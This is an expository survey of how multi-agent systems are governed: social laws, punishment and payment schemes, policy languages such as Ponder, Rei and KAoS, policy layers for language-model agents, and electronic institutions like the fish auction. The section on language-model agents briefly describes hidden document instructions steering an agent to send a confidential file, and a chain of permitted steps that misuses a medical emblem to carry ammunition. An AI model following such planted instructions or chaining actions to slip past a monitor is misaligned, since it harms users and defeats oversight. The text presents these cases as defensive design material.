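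To find such a law, Shi and Naumov list every harmful combination of actions and look for the smallest set of bans that includes at least one action from each. They prove this equivalent to the vertex cover problem in hypergraphs, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But researchers have long studied fast ways to find approximate answers, and a designer can use these methods to get a law that may contain more bans than necessary, within a known limit.

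Shi and Naumov also consider weaker laws that leave room for negotiation but ensure that someone is responsible if the fish die. Banning factory A from dumping on day one is enough. If all three factories dump on day one, factory A has broken the law. If they all dump on another day, factories B and C are responsible, because either could have dumped safely on day one. Such a law addresses the problem of owners blaming one another, but the factories can all obey it and still kill the fish.

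Their definition of "useful" is less demanding than Shoham and Tennenholtz's. It requires only that no harmful combination occurs when everyone obeys, so a ban on all dumping would count as useful even though the factories have to dump somewhere. Minimising the number of bans makes such laws less likely, but it does not guarantee that every agent can reach its goals.

### When actions can go wrong

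The early models usually assumed that the designer knew the possible results of every action and wanted to guarantee each goal. In practice, a robot's wheels may slip, and arriving late may be better than not arriving. Fernandez and colleagues therefore assign probabilities to the results of actions and replace goals with numerical rewards.

Their method lets each robot plan as if it were alone. Each robot calculates the best expected reward it could earn if all the others did nothing or followed some other simple default. The designer then works out the least a robot could earn on average when every robot follows such a plan. A law is α-robust if each robot still earns at least a fraction α of the reward it calculated. For example, if a robot calculated a reward of 100 and α is 0.9, it will earn at least 90 on average.

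Fernandez and colleagues illustrate this with two robots at opposite corners of a two-by-two grid, each trying to reach the other's corner. Each can go clockwise or anticlockwise, so without a law they may collide in an empty corner, and neither can guarantee itself any reward. If a law makes both move clockwise, they pass through different corners and both arrive.

To find the highest possible α, the designer first solves each robot's planning problem separately and notes all the actions that tie for best. Then, for each robot, she finds the combination of these actions that would be worst for it. The search is manageable because it ignores plans that no robot would choose when planning as though it were alone.

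A law with a high α can still be a bad one. Suppose that a speed limit raises α from 0.9 to 1, but slows the robots so much that each can expect a reward of only 60 instead of 100. Each robot's guaranteed reward then falls from 90 to 60. Fernandez and colleagues found similar trade-offs in simulations with two robots on grids two squares wide, where fast robots sometimes slipped into the wrong square. A rule to go slowly helped robots passing in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes. For robots swapping corners under a clockwise rule, it helped on short grids but did more harm than good on long ones. These were toy environments, and the program only checked laws that people had proposed. They leave the automatic search for laws in uncertain environments to future work.

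### What if disobedience pays?

A proof that a law is useful shows what happens when every agent obeys it, but not whether a builder should make their own agent obey. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of this field since Shoham and Tennenholtz's work. Fernandez and colleagues still make this assumption.

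The main objection is that a social law can be useful without being stable. Zlotkin and Rosenschein require stability, meaning that no designer should gain by switching to another strategy.

Keeping to the right usually meets this condition, but the tool rule does not. The snaking route may also fail, because a robot that turned round to reach the square behind it would save 398 moves and, in a nearly empty warehouse, would seldom hit anything.

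Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishing robots are an answer to this objection. In the warehouse game, obeying pays 2, while a law-breaker earns 10 from an obedient robot and −5 from a punisher. With p punishers and c other law-abiding robots, breaking the law is worse than obeying it if

(10c − 5p) / (c + p) < 2

Multiplying out gives 8c < 7p, so the ratio of p to c must be more than 8 to 7. If the law-breaker shares the warehouse with 15 other robots, its average payoff is 10 minus the number of punishers. Eight punishers reduce it to 2, the same as the payoff for obeying, so the designer needs at least nine to make breaking the law worse than obeying it.

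The game limits how heavy the punishment can be, because a law-breaker that meets a punisher can always secure −5 by continuing to exploit. Brafman and Tennenholtz show how to find the harshest punishment in any two-player game of this kind. The punisher ignores its own payoff and chooses the strategy that minimises its opponent's maximum payoff. In the warehouse game, the punisher happens to do better by punishing than by obeying, earning −5 against a law-breaker instead of −10.

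The choice of law also affects how many punishers the designer needs. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a version of the game in which two obedient robots earn 0 each, while an exploiter still takes 10 from an obedient robot. The robots' total payoff is the same whether both cooperate or one gives way to the other. If the law requires both to cooperate, a law-breaker can gain 10 at each meeting with an obedient robot. If the law instead requires one robot, chosen at random, to give way, the other robot has no reason to break the law. The robot that must give way can gain only 5 by refusing, so the average gain from breaking the law falls to 2.5. By their general formula, a designer dealing with one law-breaker among 15 other robots would need eleven punishers under the cooperative law but only six under the law that makes one robot give way.

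If the threat of punishment works, nobody breaks the law and the punishers never have to act. For it to work, newcomers must know of the punishment and maximise their expected payoff, and there must be reliable robots that can observe violations or learn of them from others. Robots must also meet repeatedly and at random, so that a law-breaker cannot avoid the punishers. Law-breakers who meet each other must do no better than they would by obeying.

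The assumption about random meetings is especially doubtful in a warehouse. A robot that takes one wrench and never returns cannot be punished in later meetings, and a robot that can recognise punishers may avoid them. If punishers miss some violations, the designer needs more punishers or a heavier punishment. The proposal also assumes that the designer can afford to supply many of the robots herself. In an open system where most agents belong to other people, she may not control enough of them.

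### Paying agents to accept restrictions

Wu and colleagues take the opposite approach and pay agents for the freedom they give up. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants who have private information. Here, the private information is how much an agent loses from each restriction. If the designer paid agents whatever loss they reported, they would have reason to exaggerate.

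The designer therefore buys restrictions in an auction. Each agent reports its cost for each action it gives up, and the designer chooses the law with the best balance between its value to her and what she expects to pay. For each restriction she buys, she pays the agent the highest price it could have asked without losing the sale. Suppose that returning a tool costs the newcomer 3, and the designer would pay up to 5. He receives 5 whether he asks for 3 or 4, but sells nothing if he asks for 6, so he cannot gain by exaggerating. Wu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is always an agent's best choice, and that an honest agent does not expect to lose by taking part.

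In one example, two agents share a storage device and take turns controlling it. The designer assigns a value to each property she wants, such as that neither agent ever writes while the other is in control. The table compares three possible laws using the agents' true costs.

| Law | Value to the designer | Cost to the agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may write while the other is in control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
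| The same, and an agent in control must write at once | 106 | 50 | 56 |

Requiring an agent to write immediately stops it from holding on to the device, much as a time limit stops a robot from keeping the wrench. The requirement gives the designer the most valuable system, but it adds 16 to the value and 25 to the agents' costs, so the law with only two bans is better.

Finding the best law in such an auction is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues translate the problem into an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. Their method assumes that the designer knows roughly how the agents' costs are distributed, and that every action an agent gives up costs it the same amount.

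Wu and colleagues call their method "self-enforcing", but they show only that agents do better by accepting the law and the payment than by staying out. Their model deletes the forbidden actions once the auction is over. In a real warehouse, the newcomer could take the payment and program his robot to keep the wrench anyway. The designer could withhold the money until the wrench was back on its shelf, but then she would need a reliable way to check.

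## How do policies constrain agents while they run?

A social law works only if owners write it into their agents. The warehouse designer can instead store a policy on equipment she controls, such as the gate's computer, and apply it to any robot that uses the equipment.

The approach comes from network management. Large computer networks rely on programs called automated managers for routine work such as backups. When the rules were part of a manager's code, moving a nightly backup from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. meant editing the program, stopping it and loading a new version. Sloman (1994), in *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems*, described keeping the rules separate from the code and having the manager interpret them as it runs. An administrator could then move the backup by changing a rule, and another organisation could use the same manager with different rules.

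Automated managers usually belonged to the organisation that wrote the rules, but agents in an open system do not. *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* (Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) therefore stresses that policies can regulate a program without its consent or cooperation.

### Four types of policy

Authorisation policies concern what an agent may do, and obligation policies concern what it must do. Both can be positive or negative:

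- A positive authorisation permits an action, such as "repair robots may take tools out of the building".
- A negative authorisation forbids one, such as "no robot may take a tool out of the building".
- A positive obligation requires an action, such as "a borrower must return a tool within an hour".
- A negative obligation waives a requirement, such as "a robot with a nearly empty battery need not return its tool on time".

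Definitions of "obligation" vary. In *Conflict analysis for management policies*, Lupu and Sloman say obligation policies state what a manager must or must not do, so a negative obligation is a kind of ban. Ponder, a policy language from Imperial College London, has a separate "refrain" policy for such bans.

A refrain policy is enforced by the agent it restricts, rather than by the target of the action, as a negative authorisation is. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of test engineers who must not disclose results to analysts while a test is in progress. The analysts would be happy to receive the results, so the engineers' side has to withhold them. In the warehouse, a refrain policy would again rely on internal control, because the newcomer's own robot would have to enforce it.

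### From request to action

Suppose that a robot arrives at the exit with a borrowed wrench. KAoS, a policy system developed at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, would divide the work between two components, an Enforcer and a Guard:

1. The Enforcer, here the program that operates the gate, intercepts the robot's attempt to leave. It describes the action to the Guard, including who is acting and what the robot is carrying.
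2. The Guard searches its stored policies for any that cover this action.
3. If it finds none, it applies a default. One possible default permits everything that no policy forbids, and the other forbids everything that no policy permits.
4. The Guard returns its decision, and the Enforcer opens the gate or keeps it shut.

The Guard usually looks up the answer locally instead of inferring it logically. Tonti and colleagues say this is for speed and robustness.

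Some systems can also alter a request. In one example from Damianou and colleagues, a policy lets certain staff hold video conferences with their American counterparts, but a filter replaces the bandwidth the caller requested with 2 megabits per second until 7 p.m. and 3 afterwards. Filters can also alter results. A location service might show colleagues which room someone is in, but show outsiders only whether that person is at work. The system has to look up the location before it can decide how much to reveal, so checking the request beforehand is not enough.

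Obligations need a different mechanism, because a gate that refuses requests cannot make a robot return a wrench. In Ponder, an obligation consists of an event, an optional condition and one or more actions. For example, when three logins in a row fail with the same user name, the security administrator's program disables the account and records the failure. A similar policy could alert the storekeeper when a loan passes one hour. KAoS can monitor whether an agent meets an obligation, or use components called enablers to help it do so.

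These controls work only on actions that pass through an Enforcer. If the warehouse has an unguarded loading dock, the newcomer's robot can leave through it even if a policy forbids it. KAoS adds its controls to the platform that agents run on, so it can govern agents that were not designed for it. But Tonti and colleagues acknowledge that intercepting an agent's messages might require adding code to the agent itself. The operator of an open system cannot add that code, so she can enforce policies only on actions that use equipment or software she controls.

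### Ponder, Rei and KAoS compared

Tonti and colleagues compared Ponder and KAoS with Rei, a policy language for environments with many connected devices. They wrote the same rule in all three: professors may send examination grades to their students, but only if the grades are encrypted and the institute's director approves.

Someone writing a rule in Ponder had to know the name of the software object that carried messages and the exact command for using it, while in KAoS they could describe a general class of action, such as encrypted communication from a professor to a student. KAoS does this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records how categories are related. If a warehouse's ontology classes a torque wrench as a wrench and a wrench as a tool, a rule about tools automatically covers torque wrenches. Rei also uses an ontology, but its rules resemble statements in Prolog, a logic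 programming language.

| | Ponder | Rei | KAoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | Readable rules about operations on software objects | Compact logical rules, difficult for people without training in logic | Ontology-based rules, which users write through a graphical tool |
| **Conflicts** | A prototype tool detects them | The engine detects them, and rules about rules settle them | The system detects them when a user adds a policy, then ranks or rewrites the policies |
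| **Enforcement** | Specifies how enforcement components connect, but leaves others to build them | None: the engine only answers questions about what is allowed | Guards and Enforcers, but someone must write an Enforcer for each kind of action and platform |

The comparison shows a trade-off between describing a policy and enforcing it. Ponder's rules are close to the commands that programs execute, so programmers can implement them with little extra work. KAoS's rules are easier to compare with one another, but a programmer has to work out what "encrypted communication" means on a particular computer. Tonti and colleagues also report that nobody could change Ponder's compiled policies at run time, although an example from Damianou and colleagues authorises administrators to load, remove, enable and disable whole policies.

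Tonti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on KAoS, concluded that ontologies had more advantages than drawbacks. They compared designs but did not measure how many mistakes users made or how fast each system ran. De Coi and Olmedilla (2008), in *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages*, called the work "rather an argument for ontology-based systems". About a decade after the comparison, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari surveyed the field in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*. They found no commonly accepted policy language and described Ponder as the most influential of the rule-based ones.

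KAoS had an early trial in the Coalition Agents Experiment, reported in 2002, in which software agents from several organisations supported a fictional multinational military operation. The trial showed that KAoS could group separately built agents and apply policies to them. It was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, and it did not measure how much harm the policies prevented or how often they stopped agents from doing something useful. *Applying KAoS Services to Ensure Policy Compliance for Semantic Web Services Workflow* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes a different project, in coalition search and rescue, that used KAoS to check sequences of web services both when assembling them and when carrying them out.

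### When two policies conflict

The warehouse designer has forbidden robots to take tools out of the building, but repair robots need tools for work outside. She adds a policy that permits repair robots to take tools out. When a repair robot reaches the gate with a wrench, the first policy forbids it to take the wrench out and the second permits it.

There are three common ways to settle such a conflict. Bans can always override permissions, the policy with the higher priority can win, or the more specific policy can win. To see how they differ, suppose that the designer also wants to keep delicate measuring gauges indoors. She now has three policies:

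- A: No robot may take a tool out of the building (priority 10).
- B: Repair robots may take tools out of the building (priority 20).
- C: No robot may take a gauge out of the building (priority 30).

| Who wants to leave | Bans override | Higher priority wins | More specific policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot with a wrench | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Repair robot with a wrench | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
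| Repair robot with a gauge | Refuse | Refuse | Undecided |

Letting bans override permissions is simple, and the designer can withdraw a permission at once by adding a ban. But this rule makes policy B useless, so to let repair robots out, she would have to rewrite policy A to exempt them.

Specificity handles this exception because repair robots are a subset of all robots. It fails for the gauge because policy B is more specific about the robot and policy C is more specific about the tool. Priorities resolve every conflict as long as no two conflicting policies have the same number, but someone has to rank the policies sensibly.

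The designer can avoid some conflicts by assigning policies to roles. If policy A applies only to borrowers and policy B only to repairers, a robot on repair duty can take a wrench outside, and loses that permission when its shift ends. In Ponder, a role groups the policies for a position, so an administrator can assign someone new to the position without rewriting the policies. But if a robot is both a borrower and a repairer, both policies apply, and the designer again needs a way to choose between them.

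Rei lets administrators set such priorities with "meta-policies", which are policies about policies. KAoS checks for conflicts whenever a user adds a policy. It can rank the conflicting policies or generate new ones that don't conflict, for example by replacing policy A with a ban on all robots except repair robots.

Some conflicts are harder to detect because the policies do not contradict each other. One policy may permit an employee to submit a budget and another may permit the same employee to approve it. Each is reasonable, but together they let someone approve their own spending. Damianou and colleagues show how a Ponder meta-policy can search for this combination and report it, but the administrator must already know that the combination is dangerous.

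Someone must also have the authority to set priorities. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who is registered at a clinic in one country but wants a vaccination near his home in another. His eligibility may depend on policies from both countries, which can be inconsistent and change often. Neither country's priority numbers bind the other, so software cannot resolve a conflict until the health authorities agree whose policy takes precedence.

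### One gate or many controllers

A single gate computer has the usual weaknesses of a central decision-maker. Law-governed interaction, developed by the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky, spreads the work of enforcement by giving each agent its own controller. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) credits Minsky's work with formalising the principle that an external mechanism, rather than each agent, should enforce interaction policies.

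An agent sends and receives all its messages through its controller. Every controller in the group applies the same law and keeps a small record of its agent's past interactions. When the agent sends a message, the controller uses the law and this record to decide whether to forward, change or block it. The recipient's controller applies the law again when the message arrives.

Suppose the law allows each robot one tool at a time. A robot asks the storekeeper for a wrench, and its controller forwards the request because the robot has nothing on loan. When the storekeeper's confirmation arrives, the controller records the loan and blocks further requests until the storekeeper confirms that the wrench is back. The controller does not need to consult a central computer or any other robot's record.

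This works well for rules about individual agents. A limit on the whole group, such as no more than five wrenches on loan at once, is harder to enforce because no controller has the total. The law could require all requests for wrenches to go through one agent that counts them, but this partly restores the central gate.

The system also needs controllers that owners cannot tamper with. Controllers govern messages, so they cannot stop a robot from taking a wrench off an open shelf without asking. The designer would need a locked cabinet or a gate to prevent that.

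### Policies for language-model agents

Agents built on language models act on the world by calling tools, such as a mail program or a database. Designers can put a policy layer between the agent and its tools to check each call before the tool runs. A rule in such a layer can have three parts:

- The trigger is the event that brings the rule into play, such as an attempt to send an email.
- The condition is what must be true for the rule to apply, such as a confidential attachment and a recipient outside the company.
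- The response is what the layer does, such as refusing the call or holding it until a person approves it.

Ponder's obligations have a similar structure, but they respond to events that have already happened, whereas this layer acts before the email goes out. It can also protect against attackers who hide instructions in a document the agent reads. Even if those instructions lead the agent to try to send a confidential file, the layer can block the call.

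Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language for this purpose. In their main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The application's developer writes policies for the task before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change them. When the agent tries to send an email, the system checks four things:

- whether the text is classified as public
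- whether it came from the program that removes the private parts
- whether the address came from the approved directory
- whether the agent still has permission to send an email

The last check uses two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application. If the user allows two emails but the application allows only one, the system refuses the second. The system counts each attempt before the mail program runs, so failed attempts count too. This prevents an agent that wrongly believes the first email did not arrive from sending a second copy, but if the first attempt did fail, Alice may not get the report.

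Limits on how many times a permission can be used make policies harder to change safely, because broadening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden action. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A and file B once each. The system searches the agent's permissions in order and finds one for deleting B, followed by one for deleting A. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone broadens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. Only the permission for A is left, so the agent cannot delete B but could delete A a second time.

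For certain changes, Agenra can check in advance that every sequence of calls that worked before will still work. Passing this check does not show that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves every earlier sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice.

Robots need supervision both before and during an action. A policy layer can block an email before anything happens, but a robot may already be carrying a heavy object when a person walks into its path. Qin and colleagues therefore propose a layer that checks an action beforehand, monitors the robot as it moves, and can interrupt it, start a recovery procedure or hand control to a person. The policies can vary with the setting, so an action the robot may perform freely in simulation can require approval near people.

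### Harm that no single action reveals

A policy that examines each action separately can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of several policy layers that check one call at a time, including AgentSpec and Progent. Their example is an agent that organises medical evacuation flights in a war.

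The agent first requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, then plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a medical flight. Next it amends the cargo list. The load type is still "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition. Finally, the aircraft is to cross the line. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but together they would misuse the medical emblem to carry ammunition.

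Kekatos and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps track of earlier steps and combines information about location, timing and text. It tests each proposed action on a copy of its model of the situation, and lets the agent proceed only if the result complies with the rules. In this case, it would block the crossing. An electronic institution instead specifies which interactions may follow one another.

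Remembering one agent's actions is still not enough when the harm comes from several agents together. Greenwald and Kephart's pricebots, for example, kept prices high without any of them breaking a rule. A policy could cap every seller's price at 0.80, and a Guard could enforce the cap on one seller without knowing anything about the others. But someone would first have to notice the problem and choose the figure. If the production cost later rose from 0.50 to 0.90, honest sellers could not cover it under the cap.

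Policies therefore depend on people foreseeing what agents might do. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out that their system cannot enforce a rule nobody has written. In the report example, a policy that checks only whether the text is public would let the agent send Alice public text from an unrelated source.

A default covers cases that nobody foresaw, but it can be wrong in either direction. If robots in the warehouse may do anything that no policy forbids, one can harm others in a way that nobody thought to ban. If they may do only what a policy permits, a robot fleeing a fire with a wrench in its gripper will be stopped at the gate, unless the designer has thought of fires and added an exception.

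## How does an electronic institution govern its participants?

An electronic institution governs a whole activity, unlike a policy at the warehouse gate, which governs one action, such as leaving with a wrench. The institution applies from the moment an agent asks to take part until it leaves, and specifies which steps may follow one another. Participants can act only through the software that runs the activity.

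The underlying idea comes from the economic historian Douglass North, who compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the teams that play it. The teams try to win by skill, strategy and sometimes foul play. North treated the study of the rules as separate from the study of the teams' strategies. Fornara and Balke-Visser, in the Journal of Applied Logics, describe his distinction as a popular reference point in research on agents. The distinction suits open systems because a designer can write rules without knowing the strategies of the agents that will arrive. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005), in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, likewise present electronic institutions as the rules of the game for societies of agents.

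### The fish auction

*Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1997) based the first detailed model of an electronic institution on the fish market at Blanes, on the Catalan coast. An auctioneer there calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer accepts. The market's rules also cover who may buy and sell, how sellers present and deliver their fish, how people behave in the building, and whether they keep commitments made in public. Noriega credited these rules with keeping the negotiations fair and the traders accountable.

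He proposed similar environments for software agents built by different people, in which components called governors would enforce restrictions on what the agents could do. He also helped build a computer version of the auction house, which was later used to test competing trading agents.

Everything agents do in an electronic institution is part of a dialogue. They offer a box for sale, bid for it and pay for it by sending messages. Software can check each message against the rules without knowing why the agent sent it.

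### The parts of the model

Researchers extended the fish market's design to other kinds of institution. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) sets out the resulting model, which combines a shared language, roles, conversations, a network linking the conversations, and obligations.

The shared language defines the types of message agents can send and the vocabulary they can use. An agent must have a role, such as buyer or auctioneer, before it can send any message. A designer can make roles mutually exclusive, for example to stop an auctioneer from bidding in its own auction.

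A scene is a conversation limited to permitted moves. Its designer draws it as states connected by arrows, and labels each arrow with either a message one role may send to another or a time limit. The table shows a simplified bidding scene.

| Current state | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | The auctioneer offers a box at a starting price | Price open |
| Price open | A buyer accepts the current price | Claimed |
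| Price open | Two seconds pass and nobody accepts | Price expired |
| Price expired | The auctioneer calls a lower price | Price open |
| Claimed | The auctioneer declares the box sold to that buyer | Ready |

An arrow can also carry constraints that refer to values from earlier in the conversation. For example, a constraint may require each new price to be lower than the last, or a buyer's credit to cover the price it accepts. A scene in state w accepts a message only if an arrow leads from w to some state w′, the message matches the arrow's label, and the values recorded so far satisfy the arrow's constraints. The scene then moves to w′ and records any new values. For each role, the designer specifies how many agents may take part and in which states they may enter and leave.

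The scenes form a network that Esteva and colleagues call the performative structure. It determines which roles may move from one scene to another. At some junctions an agent chooses where to go next, while at others agents must wait for one another before they continue. Agents can also open a new scene when they leave one. In one example, traders gather in a meeting room, and a manager opens a separate trading room whenever enough of them are interested in the same goods. Each trader becomes a buyer or seller when entering the trading room.

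Obligations connect what an agent does in one scene to what it must do in another. The designer writes them as rules about which messages agents have sent. For the fish auction, a rule might read:

done(bidding, "sold to b at price p") ∧ ¬done(settlement, "b pays p") → b must send "b pays p" in settlement

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If the auctioneer has declared a box sold to buyer b, and b has not yet paid, then b has to pay in the settlement scene. The software keeps a list of such obligations and removes each one when the agent fulfils it.

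García-Camino (2010), in *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems*, describes a wire manufacturer that buys copper by auction. A supplier that wins must deliver the promised quantity on time, which is a separate activity from the auction. Obligations that carry over from one activity to another can cause conflicts. For example, one rule may allow every supplier to bid in the next auction, while another bars suppliers that have missed delivery deadlines. García-Camino argues that the system should resolve such conflicts itself while it is running, and provides algorithms for doing so.

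### One buyer's visit

Suppose that an auction house specifies its market in this way, and a buyer's agent arrives with 100 euros of credit.

1. **Admission.** The agent immediately tries to bid for a box of shrimp. The software rejects the message because the agent is still in the entry scene and has no role that allows it to bid. It then applies to become a buyer and proves its credit. One of the house's own agents admits it, and the software records its new role.
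2. **Entering the auction.** The agent asks to enter the sellers' office, and the software refuses because no path in the network leads buyers there. It may go to the auction, but buyers can enter only when the bidding scene is in the "ready" state, so it waits until the current box is sold.
3. **Bidding.** The auctioneer offers a box at 120 euros, then at 110. The agent accepts 110, but the software rejects this because it exceeds the agent's credit. When the price reaches 90, the agent offers 60. The software rejects this too, because a buyer's only permitted move is to accept the current price. At 80 the agent accepts, and the scene moves to "claimed". A rival accepts the same price a moment later, but in this state no buyer may send anything.
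4. **Payment.** The auctioneer declares the box sold, which creates an obligation to pay 80 euros. The only way out for buyers leads through the settlement scene, and a buyer that owes money cannot leave that scene until it has paid. The software rejects a payment of 70 because it does not match the recorded price. When the agent pays 80, the software removes the obligation, and the agent can collect its fish and go.

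The software can reject a wrong message but cannot make an agent send the right one. The buyer might stop responding after it wins, or its owner might switch it off. The box could then return to sale after a time limit, and the house could keep a deposit it took at admission. Fornara and Balke-Visser give payment on delivery as an example of an obligation that can reasonably carry a sanction.

In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt describe a later rule language for electronic institutions that allows for obligations participants can break. A designer can use it to oblige a buyer to pay before the auctioneer closes the auction. The buyer can still miss the deadline, but the institution can fine it for doing so.

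### ISLANDER, AMELI and the governor

Designers of electronic institutions specify the rules with one program and run them with another. They specify them in ISLANDER, a graphical editor in which they draw the scenes and the network. It also checks for certain mistakes before any agent enters, such as undefined elements, parts of a conversation that agents can't reach, and conversations that can't end. If a designer forgot to let buyers leave the settlement scene after paying, for example, every honest buyer would get stuck there.

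ISLANDER can also check whether the obligations are consistent with the rest of the specification, but this takes much more computation. Artikis and Pitt point out that the designer must list all possible values of every variable in advance, and that the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. For example, six variables with ten possible values each have a million combinations. The check covers only obligations in a strict form, without deadlines. In *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, Huget, Esteva and colleagues (2002) checked ISLANDER's specifications using model checking, which systematically explores the states that a system can reach.

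AMELI, the program that runs the institution, can execute any specification written in ISLANDER, so the same software could run a fish auction or a tool library. *Electronic Institutions Development Environment* (Esteva, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2008) presents EIDE, a set of tools that supports every stage of building an institution. Governance graphs, which researchers have recently used to regulate language-model agents, also define states and the permitted moves between them.

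AMELI gives each agent its own governor. To bid, an agent sends its bid to its governor, which forwards it to the program managing the scene. The bid reaches the other participants only if it is valid in the scene's current state. AMELI also gives agents the information they need to take part.

A governor handles only its agent's messages and does not depend on how the agent works, so AMELI accepts agents written in any programming language and with any internal design. The warehouse newcomer's selfish program would have to follow the same procedure as a cooperative one. This addresses the problem of secret code, since the institution can govern an agent without any prediction of what it will do.

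Governors resemble the controllers in Minsky's law-governed interaction, which also stand between each agent and the others. A controller can usually decide from its own agent's record, but a governor has to use the shared state of the scene because, for example, whether a buyer may accept a price depends on whether a rival has just accepted it.

Governors have no control over what happens outside the institution. Two owners could agree by telephone that their agents will not bid against each other. Every message from both agents would be valid, and the sellers would get less for their fish.

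### When an act counts as something else

The rule that makes a raised hand count as a bid is a constitutive rule. Such rules create what Searle called institutional facts, which exist only because people accept a system of rules. He contrasted them with brute facts, such as the raised hand itself. Artikis and Pitt illustrate the difference with possession and ownership. An observer can see that someone is holding an object, but needs to know the rules of property to tell whether that person owns it.

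Constitutive rules can build on one another. Fornara and Balke-Visser give the example of an auction, where the highest bid counts as a commitment to pay the owner. In the warehouse, returning a wrench could count as ending the loan and restoring the borrower's right to take another tool. King also considers rules under which a government's vote counts as changing a rule, so an institution can use constitutive rules to change its own rules.

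Separating the two kinds of fact lets a designer use the same rules in different places. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines an institution by its roles, actions, objects and norms, without naming any particular robot or thing. A separate "grounding" connects these to the physical world. Children playing football in a meadow might choose two trees as goalposts and make Tom the goalkeeper. Robots in a laboratory could play under the same rules with a different grounding.

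In this notation, the warehouse's tool rule would be must(borrower, return, tool). The grounding might map "borrower" to the newcomer's robot, "tool" to a particular wrench, and "return" to the behaviour "put on shelf". If the designer rearranged the shelves, she would change the grounding, not the rule. But the system can apply the rule only if it can observe the behaviour. Fornara and Balke-Visser warn that it is hard to keep an institution's records up to date when sensors cannot easily detect the relevant events.

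Many acts count only when the right agent performs them. In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot called an agent's ability to create institutional facts "institutionalised power". One of their examples is a chief librarian who has the power to waive lending restrictions. A restriction lapses only if the librarian, rather than a visitor, says it no longer applies.

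Having the power to do something is different from having permission. Suppose the warehouse's storekeeper has the power to lend tools but may not lend faulty ones. If it lends a faulty wrench, it breaks a rule, but the loan is valid and the borrower still has to bring the wrench back. A borrower doesn't have the power to lend, so if it announces that it has lent itself a wrench, there is no loan, even though the announcement may not break any rule.

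Artikis and Pitt criticise electronic institutions for representing permissions and obligations but not power. An auction doesn't need to distinguish permission from power as long as governors filter every message, because they reject both a bid that breaks a rule and a bid from someone who was never a buyer. The distinction matters once the institution lets agents break rules, because it then has to decide whether a sale that broke a rule is still valid and whether to punish someone for a bid that never counted.

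### Rules attached to roles

A fish auction consists largely of conversations, but in a warehouse it may matter more who is responsible for which work. Organisational models describe a system by its groups, roles and the relationships between them. Fornara and Balke-Visser compare a role to the job of cook in a restaurant, where the customers want a good meal on time and do not mind which cook prepares it.

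One of the simplest models is agent-group-role, which Jacques Ferber and Olivier Gutknecht introduced in 1998. Agents belong to groups and play roles in them, and two agents can communicate only if they share a group. An agent may belong to several groups, so some warehouse robots could be in both a group for borrowing tools and a group for repairing the building. The model organises the agents but does not specify a borrower's obligations to the storekeeper.

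MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier presented in 2002, adds such duties. It has three parts. The structural part defines roles, groups and the links between roles. The functional part breaks an overall goal into smaller goals and bundles these into missions. The deontic part (the word refers to duty and permission) specifies which missions each role must or may take on. The table shows how the warehouse designer could use the three parts to organise tool lending.

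| Part | Specification for the warehouse |
|---|---|
| **Structural** | The tool-room group has exactly one storekeeper and at most 20 borrowers. A repairer is a special kind of borrower. The storekeeper has authority over borrowers, and no robot can be both storekeeper and borrower. |
| **Functional** | The overall goal is to finish a job and have the tool back in its place. The steps are to request the tool, issue it, use it, put it back and confirm its return. The borrowing mission consists of requesting, using and putting back. The lending mission consists of issuing and confirming. |
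| **Deontic** | A borrower must carry out the borrowing mission and put the tool back within an hour. The storekeeper must carry out the lending mission. A repairer may also take on a mission to work outside the building. |

When the newcomer's robot requests the borrower role, the software checks the structural part. It rejects the request if there are already 20 borrowers or if the robot is the storekeeper. Otherwise the robot gets the role and takes on the borrowing mission. Once the storekeeper has issued a wrench, the robot has an hour to use it and return it. If the storekeeper has not confirmed the return by then, the software can treat the obligation as violated.

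The designer has the storekeeper, rather than the borrower, confirm returns because the newcomer could otherwise program his robot to report that it had returned the wrench and then drive away with it. The designer also bars the storekeeper from borrowing so that it can't confirm its own returns.

Repairers are a kind of borrower, so they inherit the duty to return tools. MOISE+ specifications do not define which messages the robots exchange when they request and issue a tool, whereas a scene in ISLANDER does. The designer could add a scene for that conversation if the robots kept misunderstanding each other.

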